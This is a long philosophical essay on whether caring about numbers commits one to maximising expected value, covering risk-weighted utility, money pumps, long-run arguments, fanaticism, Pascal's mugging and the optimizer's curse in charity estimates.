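Nielsen and Rehbeck call an axiom violation a mistake if the person wouldn't have made it knowingly. On this definition, people who revise their choices were wrong by their own standards, so correcting them doesn't impose anyone else's. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that expected utility theory is the wrong standard for people who understand that they are violating the axioms and do so intentionally.

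Both inferences are reasonable, but they are about what people are committed to, not what is true. Educated people defended slavery for centuries after plenty of reflection. The judgement people keep after reflection is better evidence when they understand the conflict, have heard the case for each side and feel free to give up either judgement.

In an online version of their experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who scored lower on a short test of careful reasoning were more likely to revise their choices to fit the independence axiom. Some participants may therefore have revised their choices because they were deferring to a rule that looked official.

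The refusal to trade ten lives for any number of cysts has been tested even less. Kneer and Viehoff's participants did not see the argument that moves in small steps from a grave harm to a trivial one, and their refusal would deserve more weight if they kept to it after seeing that argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method could test this by letting people give up the refusal, one of the steps or transitivity, or keep them all and accept the contradiction.

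## Does caring about numbers commit us to maximising expected value?

Someone can believe that saving twice as many lives is exactly twice as good and still not want to gamble with lives. Yudkowsky's argument rules this out with a separate premise about risk, that a 90% chance of an outcome counts for exactly 90% as much as the outcome. Defenders of this premise often cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which is correct but doesn't imply the premise.

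### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. It assumes that a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states in symbols. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence means that mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two is better. Continuity means that if one lottery is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.

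Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if they had assigned a utility to every outcome and always picked the lottery with the highest expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The utilities come from the person's own choices. Suppose a health official faces Yudkowsky's choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. We set the utility of saving nobody at 0 and of saving all 500 at 1. To find the utility of saving 400, we ask her what chance of saving all 500 she would consider as good as saving 400 for certain. If she answers 80%, the utility is 0.8, in proportion to the number of lives, and she will take the gamble. If she answers 95%, the utility is 0.95 and she will refuse it.

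Both answers are compatible with all four axioms. An official who says 95% may still agree that saving 500 people is 1.25 times as good as saving 400. Her figure of 0.95 describes how she chooses between gambles, and decision theorists disagree about whether utilities also measure something real, such as how good an outcome is. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that we should maximise expected moral value, but thinks it is a bad mistake to derive this from expected utility theory, which allows risk aversion.

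### Three ways to value the same rescue

In expected utility theory, a person who is cautious about lives has a utility curve that flattens as the number of lives rises. Whether this curve makes the certain plan better depends on what the person is counting.

| Utility of an outcome | Certain plan | Gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people saved | 400 | 450 | Gamble |
| ln(1 + number of people saved) | 5.99 | 5.60 | Certain plan |
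| ln(number of people alive in the world), as a gain over saving nobody | 50 billionths | 56 billionths | Gamble |

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time a quantity doubles. The last two rows use the same kind of curve, but the first of them starts counting at this rescue, while the second counts everyone in a world assumed to have eight billion people. Five hundred people are such a small part of eight billion that the last row's curve is almost perfectly straight over that range.

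So a person who is cautious about how many people are alive will still take the gamble. To prefer the certain plan, they have to be cautious about something much smaller, such as the difference their own decision makes. *Better difference-making views* describes the standard version of this attitude, in which a person compares each option with a default, such as doing nothing, and is risk-averse about the difference. It is hard to see why that difference should matter to the patients. If officials in a hundred cities each choose the certain plan for this reason, they will save fewer people in total than they would have saved on average by gambling.

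Exponential curves avoid the question of where to start counting, but a curve that flattens enough to affect a choice about 500 people is nearly flat soon after that. Let the utility of saving n people be 1 − e^(−an), where a larger a makes the curve flatten sooner. The certain plan is better only if a is above about 0.003. Any such a also makes saving 1,600 people for certain better than a 99% chance of saving all eight billion, which is absurd.

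The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that the difficulty arises for any flattening utility curve. If someone who maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. A flattening curve therefore poorly explains caution about modest stakes, whether in money or in lives.

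### Weighting the chances

The encyclopedia describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than flip a coin for two cups or none. The first drinker can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first cup but wants to be sure of getting one. Expected utility theory has to give both drinkers the same flattening utility curve, although only the first drinker gets less out of the second cup.

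The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that the theory neglects part of what makes a choice rational, which is how much weight a person gives to what happens if things go badly. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

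Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and so on. p₂ is the chance of doing at least as well as the second outcome, and r is the person's risk function. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

Suppose the official values every life equally but cubes the chances, so that r(p) = p³. The gamble scores 0.9³ × 500, or 364.5, and the certain plan scores 400. She chooses the certain plan, even though she values the five-hundredth life as much as the first. Cubing the chances gives the same score as imagining three independent runs of the gamble and counting only the worst result. A slightly bolder official who squared the chances would score the gamble at 405 and take it.

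Buchak's rule also allows a pattern of choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953 and that no utility function can produce. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires a tenth of the utility of $5 million to exceed 11% of the utility of $1 million, and the second requires the opposite. Someone who counts every dollar equally but cubes the chances has both preferences. The first two lotteries score $5,000 and $1,331, and the last scores about $974,000, which is less than the certain million.

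Defenders of expected utility can reply that losing a near-certain million brings regret, so the outcome is worse than merely getting nothing. This reply may work for money. In the outbreak, though, the regret would be the official's, and it seems to matter little when 500 lives are at stake.

### Changing plans halfway

A more serious objection is that people who weight chances in this way are vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of choices in which someone pays for what they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices they would face. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but admits that the one for continuity does not quite work. Buchak's rule violates independence, so the argument for independence applies to it.

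Suppose there is a 50% chance that the disease will fade before the official has to act, in which case all 500 people will recover. She can decide now what to do if it doesn't fade. Planning to gamble gives a 95% chance overall that everyone lives, so with cubed chances it scores 0.95³ × 500, or about 429. Planning to play safe guarantees 400 and adds a 50% chance of another 100, so it scores 400 + 0.5³ × 100, or 412.5. So she plans to gamble. But if the disease doesn't fade, she will change her mind, because she then faces the original choice, in which she prefers the certain plan.

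If she foresees this, she will accept a worse option to commit herself in advance. Suppose she can bind herself to the gamble, but doing so means saving 490 people instead of 500 if things go well. That option scores about 420, which is still higher than 412.5, so she takes it. If things go well, ten people die because she bound herself to a plan she could have followed anyway. An official who maximised expected lives saved would plan to gamble and then do it without needing to be bound.

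One reply is that she should be resolute and stick to the plan without paying. Gustafsson objects that only the outcomes a person can still reach should affect what it is rational to choose. This principle is plausible here because, by the time she acts, there are 500 sick people and the same two plans as before. It would be strange to tell the patients that she is gambling because their disease could have faded last week.

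But a defender of Buchak can reject the principle and insist that the official should evaluate the whole course of events. Gustafsson also argues, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, that different versions of independence need different supporting assumptions. So the objection shows that risk weighting has a real drawback, but doesn't prove that accepting this drawback is irrational.

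### The long run

The most familiar argument for maximising expected value is that it works best over many choices. If the health agency gambles in all hundred of its independent choices, for example, it is almost certain to save more people than if it never gambles.

Zhao points out two gaps in the simple version of this argument. Risk-averse people, by definition, give extra weight to bad outcomes, so a small chance of doing worse may still trouble them. And many decisions come up only once, so we need a reason to think that the results of repeating them matter.

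Zhao's own version treats each decision as part of a long series of different decisions, made over one person's lifetime or by many people. Everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse would want the whole series to follow expected value. If that preference should guide each choice in the series, we should follow expected value every time. This argument has some force against Buchak's official. When she cubes the chances, gambling in 100 independent outbreaks of 500 people scores about 43,700, compared with 40,000 for playing safe. She would therefore choose gambling as a policy, even though she would refuse a single gamble.

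This argument is weaker when the risks aren't independent. Suppose the gamble in all 100 cities is the same new vaccine, which either works everywhere or fails everywhere. The policy then has a 10% chance of saving nobody, so the cautious official scores it at 36,450 and rejects it. Correlated risks also matter to donors. Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that risk aversion can be a good reason to divide money among several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one.

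The argument also fails when one decision is much larger than the rest. A hundred well-judged responses to local outbreaks can't make up for losing a gamble with 50 million lives. If losing would end the series of decisions, there would be no later ones to average the loss against.

### A repeated bet on the world

Suppose someone offers a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and keeps offering it after each win. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

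| Rounds | Expected value (now = 1) | Value if the world survives | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 32 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1,024 | 0.12% |

After ten rounds, the expected value is up by about 22%, but the world is almost certainly gone. A person who maximises expected value should still accept the eleventh bet. In the outbreaks, wins and losses added up, so an occasional failure hardly mattered, but here they multiply, so one loss wipes out every earlier win. The long run therefore counts against the bet, because anyone who keeps playing is practically certain to end up with nothing. A gambler offered the same odds on money could stake 2% of their savings each time and would probably get slowly richer, but the stake in this bet can't be divided that way.

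In a 2022 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen put this bet to Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a major donor to effective altruist causes. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He asked to assume that the two Earths wouldn't interact and wondered how anyone could know that the offer was genuine, but then agreed to take the hypothetical as given. When Cowen suggested that taking the bet repeatedly would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

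After FTX collapsed, Caroline Ellison, who had run Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, testified at his fraud trial that he would be happy to flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it twice as good, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Flipping that coin has a higher expected value than not flipping it only if heads makes the world more than twice as good. The jury convicted him, and Judge Lewis Kaplan cited the testimony at sentencing and, as Fortune (2024) reported, saw "a risk he could do something very bad in the future".

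Caring about numbers doesn't require anyone to accept these bets. Someone's utility could be the natural logarithm of the world's population plus 1, which gives extinction a utility of 0. Eight billion people then have a utility of 22.8, while a 51% chance of sixteen billion and a 49% chance of extinction has an expected utility of only 12.0. The same utility function leads this person to accept the gamble with 500 lives and refuse the one with the world's population.

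### Taking a chance that will probably fail

The opposite worry is that maximising expected value can require people to use their one chance on something that probably won't work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses this in *On expected utility, part 2* (2022), where he compares saving one person for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. He thinks the long shot is better even if nobody will ever face the choice again, and offers three arguments.

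The first argument breaks the long shot into coin flips. If a rescuer is always willing to swap a certain rescue for a coin flip that saves twice as many people, seven swaps lead from saving one life for certain to a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is more likely to succeed and saves more people. This is a good reply to people who accept fair coin flips but reject long shots. But an official who cubes the chances would refuse the first flip, because heads would have to save eight people before she gave up saving one for certain.

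In the second argument, the rescuer draws from an urn of 100 numbered balls and saves all 1,000 people if ball 1 comes up. Whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him makes no difference to Bob, one of the thousand, since they are equally likely. If we reassign people from ball 1 to the other balls, one person at a time, until each ball saves ten, the rescuer is certain to save ten people, which is clearly better than saving one. A risk-averse rescuer will object that each reassignment is an improvement because it spreads out the successes. But no reassignment gives anybody a better chance of living, so the objection depends on caring about the pattern of rescues for its own sake.

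Carlsmith's third argument seems the strongest to me. Suppose 1,000 people are drowning and the certain plan would save one of them at random. Each person then has a 0.1% chance of living under the certain plan and a 1% chance under the long shot, so all of them want the long shot. The same is true of Yudkowsky's example if nobody knows which 400 people the certain plan would save, because each person has an 80% chance under that plan and a 90% chance under the gamble. However cautious someone is about risk, if they will either live or die, they want the higher chance of living. This supports the view in Snowden's *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019) that we should reject risk aversion when choosing for other people.

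If everyone knows who the 400 are, the argument no longer works, because the gamble lowers those people's chances of being saved in order to help the other 100. Carlsmith doubts that this knowledge should matter, since everyone would have wanted beforehand to keep it from the rescuer. The argument also counts against the bet on the world. Everyone alive would face a 49% chance of dying for a second Earth whose inhabitants would otherwise never exist, and nearly everyone would presumably vote no.

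Carlsmith's main practical example is a career spent trying to prevent a catastrophe with only a 1% chance of happening. The work will probably turn out to be unnecessary, but he thinks it can still be worth doing because so much depends on it. Risk aversion doesn't necessarily count against such a career. If someone reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, an official who cubes the chance of avoiding it values the change almost three times as highly as one who doesn't, because the change makes the worst outcome less likely. The cautious people who should avoid this career are those who want to be sure of personally making a difference.

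None of these arguments determines how bad a catastrophe would be or how likely it is. Carlsmith says people have to decide such things for themselves, but that their choices imply an answer even if they refuse to give one. He imagines a gardener who would give up ten walks to save her garden. She hears a rumour that hungry deer are nearby. If she goes for a walk anyway, she is acting as if the chance that they will come is less than 10%, whether or not she thinks anyone could estimate it.

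## What should we do about tiny probabilities of enormous stakes?

Some cases involve much smaller probabilities and much larger stakes than Carlsmith's 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. A project with a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving 10^30 lives has an expected value of ten billion lives. Anyone who ranks options by expected value must prefer it to saving a million people for certain, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

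Fanaticism is the view that, however good a certain outcome is, a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one is preferable. Likewise, a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome is worse than a certain bad one. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 that would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The donor could instead fund research into running human minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value, and still would if the malaria charity could save a billion people. The same problem arises for people who care about average welfare or give priority to the worst off, as long as they put no upper limit on how good an outcome can be.

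Some people have argued this way about real choices. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) cites a 2003 estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies. On that estimate, cutting existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives.

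### Five dollars or your wallet

Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of multiplying, also named its best-known problem. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused, far more than the 3^^^3 people in the dust specks case.

The problem remains even though the threat is absurdly unlikely. On one formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. The stranger's story needs a long description, but 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, so the stranger can make the threat vastly larger without making it much less probable. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, the expected number of deaths would still be close to 3^^^^3.

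Yudkowsky wouldn't pay the stranger. He writes that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality", and admits that he has no satisfactory solution. He worries about an AI that calculated strictly and had no instinct to laugh the stranger off. This is a large exception to "shut up and multiply", because he trusts his reaction to a particular case over the general principle. It does fit his later account of morality, in which people use some intuitions to correct others.

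Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns the threat into a promise. A mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension, and Pascal estimates a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for his wallet. The offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation and the wallet is worth one to Pascal, so he hands it over.

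When the mugger offers to return 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, Pascal wisely answers that larger promises are less believable. He loses his wallet because he later agrees to assign the same probability to every promise, however large, before he hears how much the mugger will promise.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if he got the money. But the two probabilities would have to be exactly equal, since even a tiny difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would still outweigh everything else. A better reply is a firm policy of never paying such people, for the same reason that governments refuse ransoms. That policy doesn't help Wilkinson's donor, because nobody is trying to exploit her. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) also involves no magic and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny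 chance that everyday actions affect it.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Fanaticism is hard to believe, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that rejecting it is also hard to accept. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then that ticket for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the man holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and he dies that night.

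Each swap looks like a good deal, but the whole series looks like a disaster. There are only three ways to respond:

- **Be reckless.** Accept every swap, and with them fanaticism.
- **Be timid.** Hold that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in the probability.
- **Give up transitivity.** Hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last isn't better than the first.

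Beckstead and Thomas have a good argument against timidity, even though it sounds sensible. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Now suppose we change it so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. This is surely an improvement, since a winning ticket now probably saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody.

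If every change was an improvement, a large enough prize makes up for the fall from 10% to 9.9%. A timid person has to reject one of the changes, and so refuse to save ten times as many people in order to save one life in an outcome that is 99 times less likely. The argument works for other probabilities too, so being timid only about very small ones doesn't avoid it.

### Scaling up, and looking to ancient history

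Wilkinson argues for fanaticism without assuming that people should maximise expected value. His first main argument is a dilemma for anyone who thinks that a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving people, however many, is never better than saving a million for certain. They must say whether the same chance of saving enough people would be better than saving one person for certain.

Suppose someone would not give up a large certain benefit for a 1 in 10^20 chance of any prize, however vast. They might still give up a certain benefit a million times smaller for the same chance of some vast prize. If so, multiplying both benefits by a million reverses their judgement, although the structure of the choice is the same. If they would not give up that benefit or any smaller one, then somewhere between 1 in 10^20 and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at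 the lower probability, however vast, is better than even the most trivial prize at the higher one.

The second option is very hard to accept, but the first isn't obviously absurd. Someone with a logarithmic utility function might take the gamble with 500 lives but refuse the bet on the world. This person also violates Wilkinson's principle that scale shouldn't matter, yet seems quite sensible. Wilkinson replies that, given background independence, adding more copies of each outcome shouldn't affect which gamble is better. But background independence is about the value of lives, not how much risk to take with them.

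His other main argument is about events that nobody can now affect. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving people is never better than saving one person for certain. Suppose they are also very unsure how much good and bad there was in the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know little about.

Whatever total amount of value we pick for the whole of history, saving one person makes the difference to reaching it only if everything else falls short by less than one life. That is extremely unlikely if the person's uncertainty about the value of everything else is wide enough. Winning the gamble makes up for almost any shortfall, because the prize can be as large as we like. So the gamble can give a better chance of reaching every possible total. Under stochastic dominance, a principle that even most critics of expected value accept, the gamble is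 then the better option.

The person must therefore prefer the gamble for now, but would stop preferring it if archaeologists discovered exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley, whatever that turned out to be. Wilkinson thinks it is deeply irrational to hold a preference that you know you would lose if you learned the truth.

The uncertainty has to be extremely wide, with a spread of at least a billion lives in this case for the kind of distribution Wilkinson uses as an example. Nobody should be that unsure about one Bronze Age civilisation. The argument is more realistic if it uses the number of inhabited planets in the universe. Wilkinson reports Christian Tarsney's view that reasonable uncertainty about distant planets is wide enough for stochastic dominance to favour some gambles with a chance of one in a billion, or perhaps much less. If Tarsney is right, people who reject fanaticism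 will still have to accept many gambles that look fanatical.

### Gambles better than any of their prizes

Russell examines this argument and Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies. Their argument extends separability to risky options, so that what happens in places we can't affect never changes which option is better. Russell shows that separability can't be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters.

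Imagine flipping a coin until it lands heads. In lottery W, there will be 2 happy lives if the first heads comes on the first flip, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but always one life fewer: a half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3, an eighth chance of 7. W is clearly better than either. By separability, W here and W again in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin can link the lotteries like this:

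| | Extra coin heads, W gives 2 | Extra coin heads, W gives 4 | Extra coin tails, W gives 2 | Extra coin tails, W gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| W twice | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The totals are the same in every case, so the two combinations must be equally good. Separability therefore contradicts stochastic dominance.

Defenders of fanaticism can restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The restricted principle is consistent and still supports their conclusion. Russell asks why anyone should believe the restricted principle once the general one has failed, since the reason for believing either is that distant events seem irrelevant. His challenge is fair, but the restriction isn't suspicious in itself. Mathematicians keep many rules that hold for finite sums even though they fail for infinite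 ones.

The Indus Valley argument has a more serious problem, because fanatics have the same kind of preference that Wilkinson criticises. A fanatic can always find a second prize large enough that a quarter chance of it is better than the first prize for certain, then a third prize large enough that an eighth chance of it is better than the second, and so on. For the fanatic, a gamble over all these prizes is better than any one of them.

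Suppose a fanatic can choose between two independent gambles of this kind, and the second has slightly better prizes. She prefers the second, but if she learned what it would pay, she would prefer the first, whatever the amount. So if we keep stochastic dominance, the rule that Wilkinson uses against his opponents also rules out fanaticism.

Fanatics have a related problem with infinite prizes. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than any certain good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is almost sure no infinite good is possible. It could use its resources to build a utopia. But if its members are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything looking for an infinite good, and won't stop until they are completely certain that none exists.

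### Ignoring the smallest chances

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends this idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that otherwise people can needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". According to Wilkinson, one of Monton's reasons is that we live only once. Taking long shots may bring good results on average, but nobody lives long enough to take so many that their own results approach that average.

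Wilkinson answers that many people's decisions together determine how well the world goes, so some of their long shots will eventually succeed. That depends on the odds. If eight billion people each took an independent 1 in 10^20 gamble every day for a century, the chance that anyone would win is about 1 in 340,000. At odds that long, his answer works only if he counts decision-makers across a vast or infinite universe, which he thinks plausible.

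A more serious problem for Monton is that we can divide almost any risk into pieces small enough to ignore. Suppose a disease will break out in at most one of a million villages, and the chance for each village is 1 in ten million. An official who ignores every possibility below one in a million will ignore the risk to every village, even though the chance of an outbreak somewhere is 10%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that theories of this kind inevitably depend on how people divide up the possibilities.

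One fix, from Beckstead and Thomas, is to ignore only the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. The official then has to count the outbreak, because the rule depends on the total chance of a result that bad. But small differences in probability near the threshold become enormously important. Saving one person with a probability just above the threshold is at least as good as saving 10^80 people with a probability just below it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts as fanatical as the ones it was meant to avoid or to cyclic preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

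Whether a probability is small enough to ignore also depends on which choices are grouped together. Suppose a seatbelt has a 1 in 10 million chance of saving a driver's life on any one trip. A driver who ignores chances below 1 in a million will never wear one if she considers each trip separately, even though the chance that it would save her over 50,000 trips is about 1 in 200. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it difficult to dismiss the main projects meant to protect the long-term future without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

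Thresholds are probably still a useful rule of thumb, since nobody has time to consider every remote possibility, but they are much less plausible as an account of which option is better.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on utility, so that beyond some point additional lives add almost nothing. If the limit is the value of a trillion lives at the ordinary rate, a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving any number of people is worth at most a hundred-millionth of a life. If the limit is 10^40 lives, the project that might save 10^30 people still beats saving a million for certain. We therefore can't settle the original case without choosing the limit, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

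Wherever the ceiling on value is, people near it must be extraordinarily cautious. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin flip that gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is close enough to the ceiling, the first flip is better, because the extra happy years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away.

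Distant events start to matter too. If enough good things have already happened in remote galaxies, the world's value is near its ceiling, and ending extreme poverty would hardly improve it. Russell describes a version that sets separate ceilings for events near us and events far away, then adds the two utilities. This removes the dependence on distant galaxies, but each region can still reach its ceiling, and then no number of extra happy lives there can make up for a large loss elsewhere.

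Bounded utility has a considerable advantage over fanaticism because it is consistent with stochastic dominance and never leads someone to prefer an option they know they would stop preferring no matter what they learned. Many people who dislike fanaticism may think this justifies the extra caution that bounded utility involves.

However, being unsure whether there is a ceiling on utility may be enough to make someone a fanatic. Suppose a person is 99% confident in a theory with a ceiling and 1% confident in one without. If they handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility and respect any agreement between the two theories, their overall utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, which has no ceiling because one of its parts has none. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently, for example by acting on the theory one finds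 most probable. That seems right, because otherwise anyone could win the argument just by getting their opponent to admit a little doubt.

Contributors to LessWrong were still discussing both thresholds and bounded utility functions in October 2025, eighteen years after Yudkowsky's post.

### Believing large promises less

Pascal's first instinct was to believe a larger promise less. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a more systematic version, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". If N people's lives depend on one person's choice, hardly any of them can be that person. So before looking at the evidence, I should assign a probability of at most about 1 in N to being that person. The expected number of people I would save by paying the mugger is then at most about one, however large a number the mugger names.

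The penalty is a natural explanation of why adding zeros shouldn't strengthen the mugger's case. Yudkowsky objected that it could also make us dismiss claims probable enough to take seriously. If someone really could affect 10^30 people, we might need more evidence than anyone could ever collect to overcome the penalty.

People can also misjudge tiny probabilities. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) finds that allowing for such mistakes can justify refusing a mugger who offers a hundredfold return in expectation, but does not justify refusing a large enough offer.

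Neither response shows whether fanaticism is true, because fanaticism is a view about gambles whose probabilities are already given. Someone could be sure that they should never give a mugger five dollars and still have to decide what to do about a genuine 1 in 10^20 chance of saving 10^30 people.

### Is the recoil another failure to grasp numbers?

Wilkinson thinks we should give little weight to the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people treat 1% as zero, their refusal to take a long shot may be the same kind of mistake.

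This is the argument for large number scepticism applied to small numbers, and it has similar weaknesses. People who treat a small chance as zero will undervalue long shots. But the jurors seem instead to have treated very different small chances as the same. Someone who can't feel the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 10^20 may imagine the project's chance of success as 100 trillion times higher than it is, and so find it too attractive. Failing to grasp how many 10^30 lives is would make it seem less attractive than it should. Without knowing the size of each error, we can't tell whether a person who grasped all the numbers would like the gamble more or less.

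The same doubts apply to the intuitions in favour of fanaticism. On the devil's 30,000th swap, the prize rises from 10^29,999 years to 10^30,000, and the chance of winning is about 1 in 11 trillion. Nobody can picture these numbers, so if we discard the feeling that the last ticket is worthless, we should also discard the feeling that this swap is good.

A fanatic can answer that nobody needs to picture the swap, because accepting it follows from the principle that ten times the prize is always worth a 0.1% cut in the odds. But opponents also have a principle, that nobody should give up a great and certain good for a gamble that will almost certainly yield nothing. Both principles get their appeal from familiar odds, and both sides apply them far beyond those odds.

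A better test would use numbers people know. Someone could choose between saving one person for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million people, roughly the population of Sweden. The gamble saves ten people in expectation. If people refused it as firmly as they refuse the mugger, the size of his numbers couldn't be the main reason they refuse him. If they mostly accepted it, the case for debunking their intuition about the mugger would be much stronger.

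People's recoil from such gambles is also partly good sense. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people imagining these gambles may start to wonder whether someone is tricking them or their evidence is unreliable. These suspicions are irrelevant in a thought experiment that fixes the probabilities, but they are usually right when a stranger or a fundraiser quotes a vast number. The recoil therefore deserves more weight in judging an actual appeal for money than in judging fanaticism as a theory.

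The best arguments on each side are the raffle, against timidity, and the gambles that are better than all their prizes, against fanaticism. Neither depends on picturing large numbers. Russell thinks it is premature to be confident in any of the remaining views, and Kokotajlo says it would be naive to insist that a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction should take priority over everything else. That uncertainty is a good reason not to sacrifice a million people for the project that might save 10^30, but it doesn't justify an engineer ignoring a one-in-a-million chance that a reactor will melt down.

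## How far can the estimates in the calculation be trusted?

A donor has to estimate the probabilities that a thought experiment stipulates, and a good rule applied to bad estimates can do worse than ordinary judgement. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argues against ranking options by estimated expected value, using the example of a passer-by who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Under that ranking, the passer-by would let the child drown. Two lives may well be worth twice as much as one, but the guess about research is less reliable than the passer-by's judgement that the child in front of them can be saved.

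### Choosing the highest estimate

Estimates can mislead a donor even if they are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than they estimated. An option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because someone has overestimated it.

Suppose three charities all do no good, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. With thirty charities, it will average about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

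The overestimation shrinks when the options' true values differ. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, a donor picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler first gave this overestimate as 0.22 because of an error in their simulation, and published a correction after a reader noticed it (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

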